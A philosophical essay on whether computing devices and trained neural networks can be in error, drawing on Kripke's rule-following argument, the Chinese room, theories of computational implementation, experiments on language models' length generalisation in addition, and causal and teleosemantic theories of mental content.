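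Measuring the voltages more precisely wouldn't help to choose between the readings. Examining the rest of the circuit wouldn't help either, if it consists of gates like these, because the whole circuit makes sense under both readings. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, while a gate that reverses its input still reverses it.

Connections to the world do more to determine when a device's states are correct. Suppose the first input is high when one sensor detects heat, the second is high when another detects smoke, and a high output opens a sprinkler. One engineer reads the wires as carrying the statements "there is heat" and "there is smoke", with high for true, and calls the device an AND gate. A colleague reads them as carrying "there is no heat" and "there is no smoke", with high for false, and calls it an OR gate. On both readings, a high voltage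 on the first wire is accurate only if there is heat, so the disagreement about the gate's name doesn't affect when its states are correct.

So the AND/OR ambiguity may be harmless in a device that people have connected to something. But it is the sensors and the sprinkler that make it harmless, and the device would make the same moves without them. The connections also don't solve the disjunction problem. If steam sets off the smoke sensor, the signal on the second wire might mean "smoke" and be wrong, or mean "smoke or steam" and be right.

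### Meaning as a role in inference

Inferential-role semantics holds that the meaning of a symbol is its role in inference. Logical words are its best case. The introduction rule for "and" permits inferring "A and B" from the separate premises A and B, and its elimination rules permit inferring each premise from "A and B". Someone who has mastered these inferences seems to understand "and" completely. If other words worked this way, part of the meaning of "horse" would be the inference from "this is a horse" to "this is an animal". Researchers could then look for the content of a network's state in what later layers do with it, without asking what anyone takes it to mean.

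The three rules for # have the same form as the rules for "and", but they also fit "or" if the moves preserve falsity. To exclude "or", the theory has to assume that the moves are inferences from things one accepts to other things one accepts. That assumption is reasonable for people, who have beliefs and make assertions, but it needs an argument for a device that only changes voltages.

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior raised a different problem by inventing a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

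1. From A, derive "A tonk B".
2. From "A tonk B", derive B.

The first rule takes us from "this is a cow" to "this is a cow tonk this is a horse", and the second takes us from there to "this is a horse". Since B can be any sentence, these rules let us derive any sentence from any other. The rules for "tonk" are as clear as those for "and", so clear rules can't be enough to give a symbol a meaning. *Tonk, Syntax, Semantics, Pragmatics* notes that no ordinary truth table fits the rules for "tonk". If A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

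Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that new rules must not change which old statements follow from which. *Inferentialism structure and conservativeness* gives the exact condition, which logicians call conservative extension. If a new symbol is added to a system L to form L′, then for any premises X and conclusion A that contain only old symbols, A can be derived from X in L′ only if it could already be derived in L. "And" normally passes, because anything one can reach by introducing it and then eliminating it was already available. "Tonk" fails, because it lets one derive "this is a horse" from "this is a cow".

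This reply is useful to someone who believes in intrinsic norms, because it makes the test of a symbol's rules depend on the rest of the system and not on an interpreter. But it assumes that the old derivations are correct, so it can't explain why they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also discusses problems with treating the condition as sufficient. Romero Rodríguez adds that "tonk" causes trouble only where derivability is transitive, meaning that one can chain derivations together. Belnap himself had noticed that the rules might suit a system without this property. Whether a rule is defective can therefore depend on the general structure of the system it is added to.

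Ordinary mistakes are harder for the theory to handle than "tonk". Suppose a machine that works through derivations with # overheats and derives (p # q) from p alone. If every transition counts towards the meaning of #, then # never meant "and" in this machine. It meant something whose rules allow this derivation when the machine overheats, so the machine used it correctly. Likewise, if the quirk that turned an active horse direction into a higher score for "barn" is part of the direction's role, it can't be a misuse of the direction.

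The disjunction problem arises again here, this time for how a state is used rather than when it occurs. To allow for error, the theory must count some transitions as giving the symbol its meaning and the others as errors. In a formal system, the written rules make this distinction. Nobody wrote such rules for the horse direction, and counting only the most frequent transitions as giving the direction its meaning would need further defence, since a frequent transition could be a mistake.

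### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument is meant to show that following every rule perfectly wouldn't give a system's symbols meaning. In the version MIT provides as a course reading, Searle, who doesn't know Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the book he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. Although he is running a program for understanding Chinese, he doesn't understand the language.

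The story is meant to support his claim that running a program is never enough for having a mind. That claim needs the premise that form alone isn't enough for content. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes, supports this premise with the fact that the same formal system can be interpreted in infinitely many ways.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Searle's brain and the pattern of causes and effects among the marks on paper are two different systems in the room. Searle helps the marks change, much as a chip helps a program run, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the system of marks lacks understanding. This reply weakens the thought experiment but doesn't explain where the meaning of the marks would come from.

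The argument is also about understanding, which takes more than a correctness condition. If someone asks in Chinese whether snow is black and Searle, following the book, hands back "yes", the answer is wrong even if nothing in the room understands it, because Chinese speakers have conventions for the characters. He might also have to keep tallies on scrap paper, in signs that belong to no language. These are closer to the horse direction, since no convention covers them and their shapes and rules alone wouldn't give them a meaning. But Searle's premise is only about form. A working system also has causes, effects and a history, and the premise doesn't rule out that these give its signs meaning.

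### Whether a wall can run a program

By 1990 Searle thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by assuming that a computer has symbols and rules. He now argued that physics doesn't determine even these. A carburettor is a carburettor because of its physical effects, so nobody says that you could make one out of pigeons. A computer, by contrast, is a computer because of its 0s and 1s, which he thinks somebody has to assign. He compares this to an object found in nature that is shaped like a chair but functions as one only relative to people who use it that way. He also claims that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program.

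Hilary Putnam had defended a similar claim in 1988, in more detail. His argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines that have a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.
2. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Influences from outside keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats.
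3. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
4. Define state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. The rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the automaton's sequence.

The same method works for any automaton of this kind, so if running the right program were enough for having a mind, a rock would have one. The result would be just as serious a problem for norms in networks, because whenever a network was said to have departed from its computation, some other computation would fit what it did.

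Chalmers answers that Putnam has matched only the record of a single run. A physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, including what would have happened in other circumstances. If the system were in *a*, it would have to go into *b*, however it got there. A slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 could have put it into a state that belongs to neither list. The system must also have states that correspond to the parts of the automaton it didn't visit on that run, with the right transitions between them.

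Chalmers himself shows that the reply needs some revision. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would meet these conditions for every automaton that takes no input. The result is stranger for automata with inputs. If a device that outputs zero for every number has a dial and a record of all its past inputs, then by the same definition it also implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

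Chalmers blames this on describing each state of a system as a single unit. He instead uses combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and a rule specifies how that component depends on the others. An automaton with 1,000 components that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the system would have to respond correctly from every one of them. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary collection of states does so at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Contrived counterexamples remain logically possible, but the simplest, with three components that each keep a record of all the others, would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

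An activation is already a list of components, so this definition suits neural networks well. But a computer may move data around in its memory, so a given number may not stay in one region. Chalmers accepts that such cases may require a looser condition.

Some critics reject the appeal to what would have happened. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the sequence of states of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Schweizer objects that Chalmers's condition excludes real computations. In one of Schweizer's examples, someone adds 2 and 1 by writing out the successive states of an abstract machine in pencil, and no row of digits causes the next. In another, Searle tosses a coin at each step in the Chinese room and follows the book only if the coin lands heads. If every toss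 lands heads, Searle has carried out the program, although nothing made this reliable.

These cases may show that people use "computation" more loosely than Chalmers does. They don't show that a rock has norms, because a rock provides only a record of what happened, and that record can't determine a rule for using a symbol, which also covers cases that haven't come up. In the coin-tossing case, each step still has a standard, because Searle has a book to consult and intends to follow it when the coin lands heads.

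### What a computation is about

Searle expected a reply like this one. He grants that a stricter definition could probably rule out the wall's running Wordstar, but insists that any computation still depends on an observer's interpretation. Chalmers agrees that most systems implement several computations at once and that people choose which to talk about, but he holds that whether a system implements a given one is an objective matter. He seems to be right. The animal classifier adds twice the strength along the horse direction to the score for "horse", so a strength of 6 would have added 12, and this was true before anyone described it.

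But his definition doesn't decide between the two readings of the logic gate. The device satisfies every condition for AND if high corresponds to 1, including those about inputs it never receives, and every condition for OR if high corresponds to 0. Chalmers can say that it implements both, while Schweizer concludes that there is no fact about which computation it is "actually" performing, but neither finds anything in the device that favours one reading.

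Chalmers says that computations are "specified syntactically, not semantically", and that one could implement a machine with randomly chosen rules even if no interesting interpretation fitted it. He doesn't claim to have explained content. He expects it to depend on causes too, but he wants the notions of computation and content to be independent of each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply a more exact version of his idea to trained networks, whose internal numbers researchers can change at will. They warn that overly lax rules for matching a network to a computation may allow too many claims about what the network's states represent.

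Chalmers's conditions therefore leave the choice between "horse" and "horse or dim cow" open. They also describe only what a system would do, not what it should do. If a damaged chip in the animal classifier always added 3 to the score for "horse" where the undamaged one would have added 8, the hardware would now implement a different computation. To call that an error, someone would have to show that the hardware should still have performed the original computation.

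## Malfunction and the question of which rule a machine follows

The damaged chip that adds 3 instead of 8 is in error only if it should still have performed the original computation. Most people would say it should, because engineers built it to do that. Saul Kripke argued that nothing in a machine itself could justify this answer. His argument about machines extends a better-known one about people, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which uses addition as its main example.

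### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out 68 + 57. They answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that the answer should have been 5, given what this person has always meant by "plus". According to the sceptic, they may have meant quus, a function defined as follows:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

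Every sum the person has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks which function the person meant by "plus" when they used the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he also grants the person a perfect memory of everything they have done and thought, so he is claiming that there is no fact about which function they meant, not that the fact is hard to discover. To answer him, one would have to name something that makes it true that the person meant plus and not quus, and that also settles how they ought to answer new questions.

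The person might reply that they learned to add x and y by making a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" they meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more items. This is Wittgenstein's regress again, because the person has used one rule to interpret another.

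### Why dispositions do not settle it

A better reply appeals to what the person would have said. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if dropped. Likewise, the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked them for 68 + 57 last year. On this dispositional account, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in during a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them. The sceptic can define another function, which the encyclopedia calls skaddition. It gives the sum for numbers people are able to add and 5 for the rest. Everything a person is disposed to say fits both addition and skaddition.

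A defender of the account could say that the person would give the sum under ideal conditions, with a bigger brain and a much longer life. But nobody knows what someone altered in this way would do. They might go insane, or start to answer in line with quus. The defender could instead stipulate that the person can carry out their intentions for large numbers, but that assumes they intend to add, which is what the sceptic questioned.

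The account also has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. The natural description is that they mean addition and keep making the same mistake. But if they mean whatever function fits their answers, they mean some other function and compute it correctly. A theorist who wants to discount these answers must already have decided that the person means addition.

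Kripke thinks these objections all arise because a disposition concerns what someone will say, while meaning should determine what they ought to say. But the objection from mistakes doesn't depend on whether meaning implies an ought. Even if meaning only sets the conditions for correct use, it must be possible for someone to be disposed to say something incorrect.

Kripke finds a solution in Wittgenstein that doesn't require a fact about the individual that settles what they mean. Instead, members of a community may say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough. Simon Blackburn replies that a community's dispositions are also finite, so they fit skaddition too. A community can correct one member's slip, but agreement among its members can't reveal a mistake they are all disposed to make.

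### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke argued, in a long footnote to his book and in lectures in 1984, that the problem also arises for machines, even though engineers can say exactly what program a machine runs. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument from a transcript of one of the lectures, in which Kripke speaks for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

Kripke's target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than by what they are made of. One version compares mental processes to steps in a program. Mechanical and electronic adders both carry a one, the first by turning a gear and the second with a pulse. On this view, multiplying in one's head would likewise be the brain running a program for multiplication. Kripke asks what would make the brain's program a program for multiplication, and he considers three answers.

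A brain has limited storage, so the fair comparison is with a finite-state automaton. No program on such a machine can multiply every pair of numbers, so the simplest account of a multiplication program, that it gives the product of any two numbers, doesn't fit. The machine can add numbers of any length if it reads them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a one. But to multiply 1,000 by 1,000, it must keep writing zeros after it has read the last digit and then write a 1 in the right place. The longer the numbers, the further it has to count before it writes the 1, and with a fixed number of states it can't keep count beyond some length.

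One could compare the brain instead to a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. Kripke points out that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and that every physical machine that runs it is imperfect. Each one sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its outputs never match multiplication for all numbers. They match other functions just as well. One of these, which Burgess calls nultiplication, gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. He suggests setting N to a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That may be too small, since encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits, but one can choose an N with more digits than there are particles. No machine will ever receive an input that large, so what machines actually do can't show that they multiply rather than nultiply.

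The remaining answer is that a machine multiplies if it would give the product whenever it wasn't malfunctioning. Burgess considers Kripke's reply the most important point in the discussion. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, so "this machine is malfunctioning" doesn't describe a purely physical property. The physical facts can at most determine whether a machine is malfunctioning relative to a particular program. The same machine can be malfunctioning relative to one program and not another, so malfunction can't be used to find out which program it runs.

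A pocket calculator that shows 0 whenever a product has nine digits is faulty if it is a multiplier, but it works properly if it is a device for computing a function that gives the product up to eight digits and 0 for nine. If a loose wire made it show a correct nine-digit product, that would be normal operation for a multiplier but a malfunction for the other device. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the problem as circular. We need to know which function a machine computes to set its breakdowns aside, but we need to set its breakdowns aside to tell which function it computes.

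People rarely notice the problem because they know who made their calculators and what for. A machine that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky would have no such background, and the brain doesn't have a human designer either. Burgess adds that even a divine designer wouldn't help unless he had told us his intentions.

The argument refutes the view that a machine's physical workings alone can determine a standard for it, but it doesn't show that only a designer could supply one. Burgess assumes that purpose requires an agent, and therefore that a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood but not that they are for pumping it. This assumption conflicts with theories that derive functions from natural selection, and the argument about malfunction gives no independent reason to accept it.

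In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) applies the argument to ordinary computers and warns that we may never know exactly what they are. This seems too pessimistic, since computers, unlike brains, have designers and users who can say what a machine is supposed to compute. But Buechner fairly asks which users get to decide, and what they would have to know to do so.

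### Attempts to answer Kripke

Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a "very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

Such an account could be amended to count only what a machine does under stated physical conditions, such as a supply of five volts and a temperature below 40 degrees. These conditions can be stated without mentioning any function, so the amendment would avoid Buechner's circle. But a machine that multiplies below 40 degrees might reliably compute something else between 60 and 80, and physics doesn't make the cooler range the correct one. The manufacturer's data sheet might, but then the standard comes from the manufacturer. The amended account could therefore establish what a machine computes in given conditions, but not that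 its behaviour in other conditions is wrong.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, and that people and machines compute the simplest function that roughly fits their answers. Kripke objects that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. He also worries that the reply may be circular, because a human measure of simplicity would itself need interpreting.

Followers of the philosopher David Lewis avoid the second difficulty by appealing to distinctions in nature that don't depend on people. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond. The cutter taps only a small part of the surface, but the stone splits along one of its own planes. Similarly, a limited number of answers might be enough to select addition because addition marks one of these natural distinctions. Burgess finds this unbelievable but offers no argument against it.

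The idea still has some merit, since "horse" does seem a more natural category than "horse or cow too dim to tell from one". But naturalness alone can't settle what a detector's function is. The ranger who counts large animals after dark needs a detector for an unnatural mixture of species, and such a detector isn't mistaken just because it responds to a cow. The theory would need a standard for how much misfit between a machine's behavior and a function is acceptable for the sake of a more natural function. If a machine gave the correct sum for every pair of numbers up to six digits and nonsense for all longer ones, it would be unclear whether it was adding badly or computing a less natural function well.

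Hannah Ginsborg also appeals to dispositions, but hers include a disposition to take one's own response as appropriate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her view as one that treats dispositional facts as irreducibly normative. For example, a child who has learned to count in twos says "42" after "40". The child takes this to be the right way to go on, and would reject "43", without first having in mind a rule that makes it right. Ginsborg calls this sense of fit primitive because it doesn't depend on knowing what one meant earlier. On her view, a person means addition if they are disposed to answer 125 and to take that answer as appropriate.

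This view describes well how people learn, and it stops the regress, since the child's sense that "42" fits isn't a further rule. It is less clear that it accounts for mistakes, because a person who answers 10 to 6 + 5 may feel just as strongly that 10 is right. The view is also hard to extend to a network that only adds. Such a network produces digits and scores for them, and giving a digit a high score isn't the same as taking it to be appropriate. A language model's statement that its answer was correct would only be another output.

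Some replies to Kripke work, if at all, only for certain words, such as names or terms for things that mattered in human evolution. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke’s paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, asks how to extend these replies to the rest of language. He assumes that a computer could in principle decide whether a word applies. The Church–Turing thesis then implies that a few basic operations, such as reading and writing a symbol, are enough to build a procedure for every word. If something fixed the meaning of those operations, it would also fix the meaning of everything built from them. Sprevak doesn't claim that this refutes the sceptic. The sceptic can still ask whether "scan" meant "squan", which is scanning except when the symbol is "57".

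Engineers can state a network's whole procedure in terms of a few basic operations. But the procedure that the animal classifier actually follows makes it label the cow at night "horse". If that procedure fixed what "horse" applied to, the cow would count as a horse. Sprevak's proposal requires a procedure that gives the correct application of a word, so one would first have to show that the classifier's procedure does this.

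### An adder that fails on long numbers

Trained networks give Kripke's problem a more definite form, because they often learn to add short numbers and then fail on longer ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, trained several language models on 50,000 sums each, with a limit on the number of digits. They then tested the models on new sums within and beyond that limit, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some results for models trained on the sums as ordinary text.

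| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that limit | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Whether these failures are malfunctions depends on what one compares them with. Suppose engineers train a small network on sums of numbers with up to three digits. The network's weights, which are the settings adjusted by training, and the program that runs them, including its rules for rounding and for choosing each digit, determine the output for every input the network can take. A patient person could work out each output by hand. Suppose the result is 530 for 372 + 158, which is correct, and 553 for 4372 + 1158, which should be 5530. The engineers run the network on a chip that is sometimes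 faulty.

| Sum | Output the weights determine | Output of the chip | Compared with the weights | Compared with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 372 + 158 | 530 | 530 | Right | Right |
| 372 + 158 | 530 | 930 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4372 + 1158 | 553 | 553 | Right | Wrong |
| 4372 + 1158 | 553 | 5530 | Wrong | Right |

The output 930 comes from a hardware fault and would disappear if the engineers ran the same file on a working chip. The output 553 is a learned failure, which every working chip would reproduce from that file. In the last row, a fault makes the chip depart from the weights but happens to produce the correct sum.

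Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which one analyses it. The adder fits this view, because when it outputs 553 it works perfectly as a device for carrying out the arithmetic in its file but fails as a device for adding.

The weights remove one source of Kripke's doubt. Nobody can say what a person would answer for numbers too long to read, but anyone can run the network on four-digit numbers and see that it does not add them. However, this makes it harder to explain how the network could make a mistake. If its rule is whatever function its weights determine, then the network follows that rule on every input, and 553 is the correct answer. Nothing in the weights specifies which function the network ought to compute.

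Suppose someone found the file on an old disk, with no record of where it came from. They could learn that it gives sums for short numbers and something else for long ones. They might call it a poor adder or say that it computes a strange function without error, and no further calculation with the weights would favour either description. As with the damaged chip in the animal classifier, even the hardware fault is an error only if the chip is supposed to run this file.

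The engineers wanted an adder, so they can judge the network's answers by addition. The training examples alone don't set that standard, because sums of three-digit numbers fit both addition and the function that the weights determine, apart from any examples the network gets wrong. It takes either the engineers' intention or some further fact about the training to make addition the standard for longer numbers.

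### Kripke's challenge as a question about testing

Barman and colleagues treat the sums a model sees in training as the counterpart of a person's past use of "plus". They conclude that good results on new examples don't establish that a model has acquired the rule, even if some fall outside the training range. A larger test would still show only a finite number of correct answers.

Their experiments also show how the same kind of examples can lead to different continuations. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B to add numbers of up to 20 digits. With ordinary training, it got none of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer. When they added a signal marking each digit's column, its accuracy on those sums rose to 34.20%. The signal didn't specify how to carry. Sums within the training range had not favoured either continuation, and the difference came from the signal.

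To test for rules more directly, they also gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. At 35 digits, it got 39% of the final sums right. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the procedure in its prompt, and checking the steps gives much better evidence.

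Such test results still don't answer Kripke. If a model wrote out every step correctly at every length tested, it would have produced another finite record, and the sceptic could describe a procedure that fits that record but departs from addition on untested cases. The failures also don't show that addition was the model's own standard. The researchers chose addition because they could specify the right answers in advance. Their tests measure how closely a model's function agrees with a rule that people selected, which is useful to know but doesn't explain what makes that rule the right one for the model.

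Longer numbers are harder to represent as well as harder to add, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two difficulties. They tested open models with 0.1 to 70 billion parameters, and they allow that tools or training on intermediate steps might let models add longer numbers. A model that fails because it loses track of a long string of digits may resemble a tired person adding a long column of figures, whom we wouldn't accuse of meaning something else by "plus".

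They also used a probe to read the last digit of the sum from the activations of one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B. After the model had ordinary training, the probe was right only 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing. After training that also rewarded the model for encoding information about the numbers, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, but the model's accuracy on sums three or four digits beyond the training range was still only 0.10%.

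Suppose researchers found a direction in such a network that was active when the last digit of the sum was 0, but was also active for some long pair of numbers whose sum ended in 3. The weights determine that activation as exactly as any other. The engineers wanted the outputs to be sums but had no intention about this direction, and researchers supplied the probe's labels later. The engineers' purpose could apply to the direction only indirectly, if the direction has the job of helping the network produce correct sums. Theories of function address whether an internal state can have a job that nobody gave it.

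## How theories of content explain error

An internal state could be right or wrong without an interpreter if some relation between the state and the world gave it content. The simplest such relation is correlation. Smoke means fire because fires regularly produce smoke, and tree rings mean years of growth because trees usually add one ring a year. These connections held before anyone noticed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several attempts to explain thought in the same way. On the simplest version, the horse direction stands for horses if it is active exactly when horses are present.

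### Measuring the correlation

Suppose 30% of the scenes the animal classifier receives contain a horse and another 5% contain a cow at night. The horse direction is active for these scenes and inactive for the other 65%.

Information theory measures such correlations in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability *p* and otherwise "no", the uncertainty is

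h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The information that a state carries about the question is the uncertainty before one checks the state, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. For the question "Is there a horse?", the calculation runs as follows:

1. Before one checks the direction, the uncertainty is h(0.30) = 0.88 bits.
2. If the direction is inactive, there is certainly no horse, so no uncertainty remains.
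3. If it is active, the probability of a horse is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, which leaves 0.59 bits.
4. It is active 35% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.59 = 0.21 bits.
5. The direction therefore carries 0.88 − 0.21 = 0.67 bits about horses.

Before we check the direction, the uncertainty about the answer to "Is there a horse or a cow at night?" is h(0.35) = 0.93 bits. Checking the direction removes all of it, so the direction carries 0.93 bits of information about the answer.

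If a state stands for whatever it correlates with best, the horse direction stands for "horse or cow at night", and its activation for the cow was accurate. Changing the percentages wouldn't avoid this result. The information a state carries about anything is at most the uncertainty about the state itself, which is 0.93 bits here, and a description that covers exactly the scenes that activate the state always reaches this limit. The best correlate is therefore always one on which no error has occurred, which is the disjunction problem.

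Other definitions of information don't solve this problem. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that there is a horse only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse is 1. When the horse direction is active, the probability of a horse is only 86%, but the probability of "horse or cow at night" is 100%. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) requires only that the state change the probability. The direction meets this condition for horses, whose probability rises from 30% to 86% when it is active, but also for "horse or cow at night", for hoofed animals and for certain patterns of pixels. Shea therefore needs something besides correlation to choose among these contents.

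A theory might base the direction's content only on what activates it in normal conditions, such as daylight. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that what a state means in good light doesn't settle what it means in bad light. A state that means "dog" in good light could mean "dog or fox" in bad light. In the same way, the horse direction could mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night.

### Dretske's learning period

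Dretske initially proposed that only the correlations during a learning period determine content. Suppose a teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs, and the lessons end once an inner state responds to dogs. If a fox later triggers that state, the learner has made a mistake. Similarly, suppose engineers trained the animal classifier only on daylight pictures, and the horse direction was active only for horses during training. Its later activation for a cow at night would then be an error.

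Fodor replied that there is no clear point at which people stop learning and start using what they have learned. This is less of a problem for a network whose engineers fix its settings after training. But he also asked what would have happened if the learner had met a fox just before the lessons ended. The fox would have triggered the state then too, so one could equally say that the learner had learned to detect dogs or foxes but had met no foxes. A cow at night would likewise have activated the horse direction on the last day of training.

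Dretske could answer that the teacher meant the learner to pick out dogs. But then the teacher's intention would determine the content, and the theory would again depend on an interpreter.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to explain what he called robustness, which Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of notes on his work, describes as the way a symbol can mean "cow" even though other things sometimes cause it. His idea, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that wrong causes depend on right ones. Cows at night activate the horse direction only because they look like horses and horses activate it. In this example, the theory requires three things:

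1. It is a law that horses activate the state.
2. Anything else that activates the state does so only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, so would cows at night, but if cows at night stopped activating it, horses still would.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

Pavlov's dogs show why the last condition is necessary. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so earlier, but their salivation doesn't mean "food".

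If the conditions hold, applying the symbol to the night-time cow is an error even without a teacher or interpreter to make it one. The main objection is that Fodor can't explain why the conditions should hold without relying on meaning. The claim that foxes trigger a dog symbol only because people mistake them for dogs is plausible, but it relies on the idea of a mistake, which the theory was supposed to explain. Considered as a physical event, a brain state can have many independent causes. For example, a well-placed electrode could produce it whether or not dogs did.

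The same difficulty arises for the animal classifier. Engineers could retrain its early layers so that cows at night still activated the horse direction but horses no longer did. The connection with cows would then survive without the connection with horses. Fodor could reply that this change is too drastic to count, but he would need a principle for deciding which changes do count. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that one has to ask whether the laws in actual cases depend on one another as Fodor requires, not just consider hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold.

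### How selection makes error possible

Teleosemantics starts instead from what a state is for. Hearts pump blood, but they also make a noise. Rubner (2022) points out in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind* that a doctor can use an abnormal noise to diagnose an illness, but hearts aren't for helping doctors. Most defenders of teleosemantics use history to explain why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a noise. There are hearts today because they helped earlier animals survive and have offspring by pumping blood, and the noise didn't contribute to this.

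On this view, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that explains why such parts still exist. Recent history matters most, so the useless eyes that some cave animals inherited from sighted ancestors no longer have the function of seeing.

A particular heart can therefore have a function that it can't perform, because its function depends on what other hearts did. This avoids the circle between function and breakdown in Kripke's argument about machines, because the history of hearts determines what they are for without assuming which present hearts are working.

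Misrepresentation follows if some states have the function of carrying information. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories has an example about rabbits and dogs, which one can extend as follows:

1. By chance, some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze.
2. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so they have more offspring, who inherit the neurons.
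3. Rabbits have the neurons today because the neurons fired for dogs, so registering dogs is their function.
4. When a log sets the neurons off, they fire without a dog and fail to do what they are for. They misrepresent the log as a dog.

Misrepresentation is then a kind of malfunction, in the broad sense that a part fails to do what it is for, even if nothing is broken. Rubner distinguishes three ways a state that represents red surfaces or depth could be wrong. Damage to the retina could make green things trigger the state for red. A stereoscope, which is not part of anyone's normal surroundings, could make a flat picture look deep. A red light could make a white wall look red even to someone with healthy eyes in ordinary surroundings. The night-time cow might be an error of this last kind.

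### Producers, consumers and the frog

Defenders of teleosemantics agree that functions determine content but disagree about which system's functions do. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. The frog's visual system produces an inner signal, whose consumer is a mechanism that controls the tongue.

Ruth Millikan starts from the signal's consumer, in this case the tongue mechanism, whose function is to feed the frog. She then asks what had to be true when the signal came on for the mechanism to feed the frog in the way that explains why frogs still have it. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means roughly "food here". The theory also covers signals between animals. When a beaver splashes the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive because there was sometimes danger,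 so the splash means "danger".

Karen Neander argues that the signal's content depends on what its producer, the frog's visual system, was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured sensitivity to it. Selection could favour frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, since these were often food. For Neander, the signal therefore means roughly "something small, dark and moving here".

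| What sets off the signal | If it means "food here" | If it means "something small, dark and moving here" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate |
| A small dark pellet that rolls past | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| A large, pale, edible grub, in the same frog | Accurate | Inaccurate |

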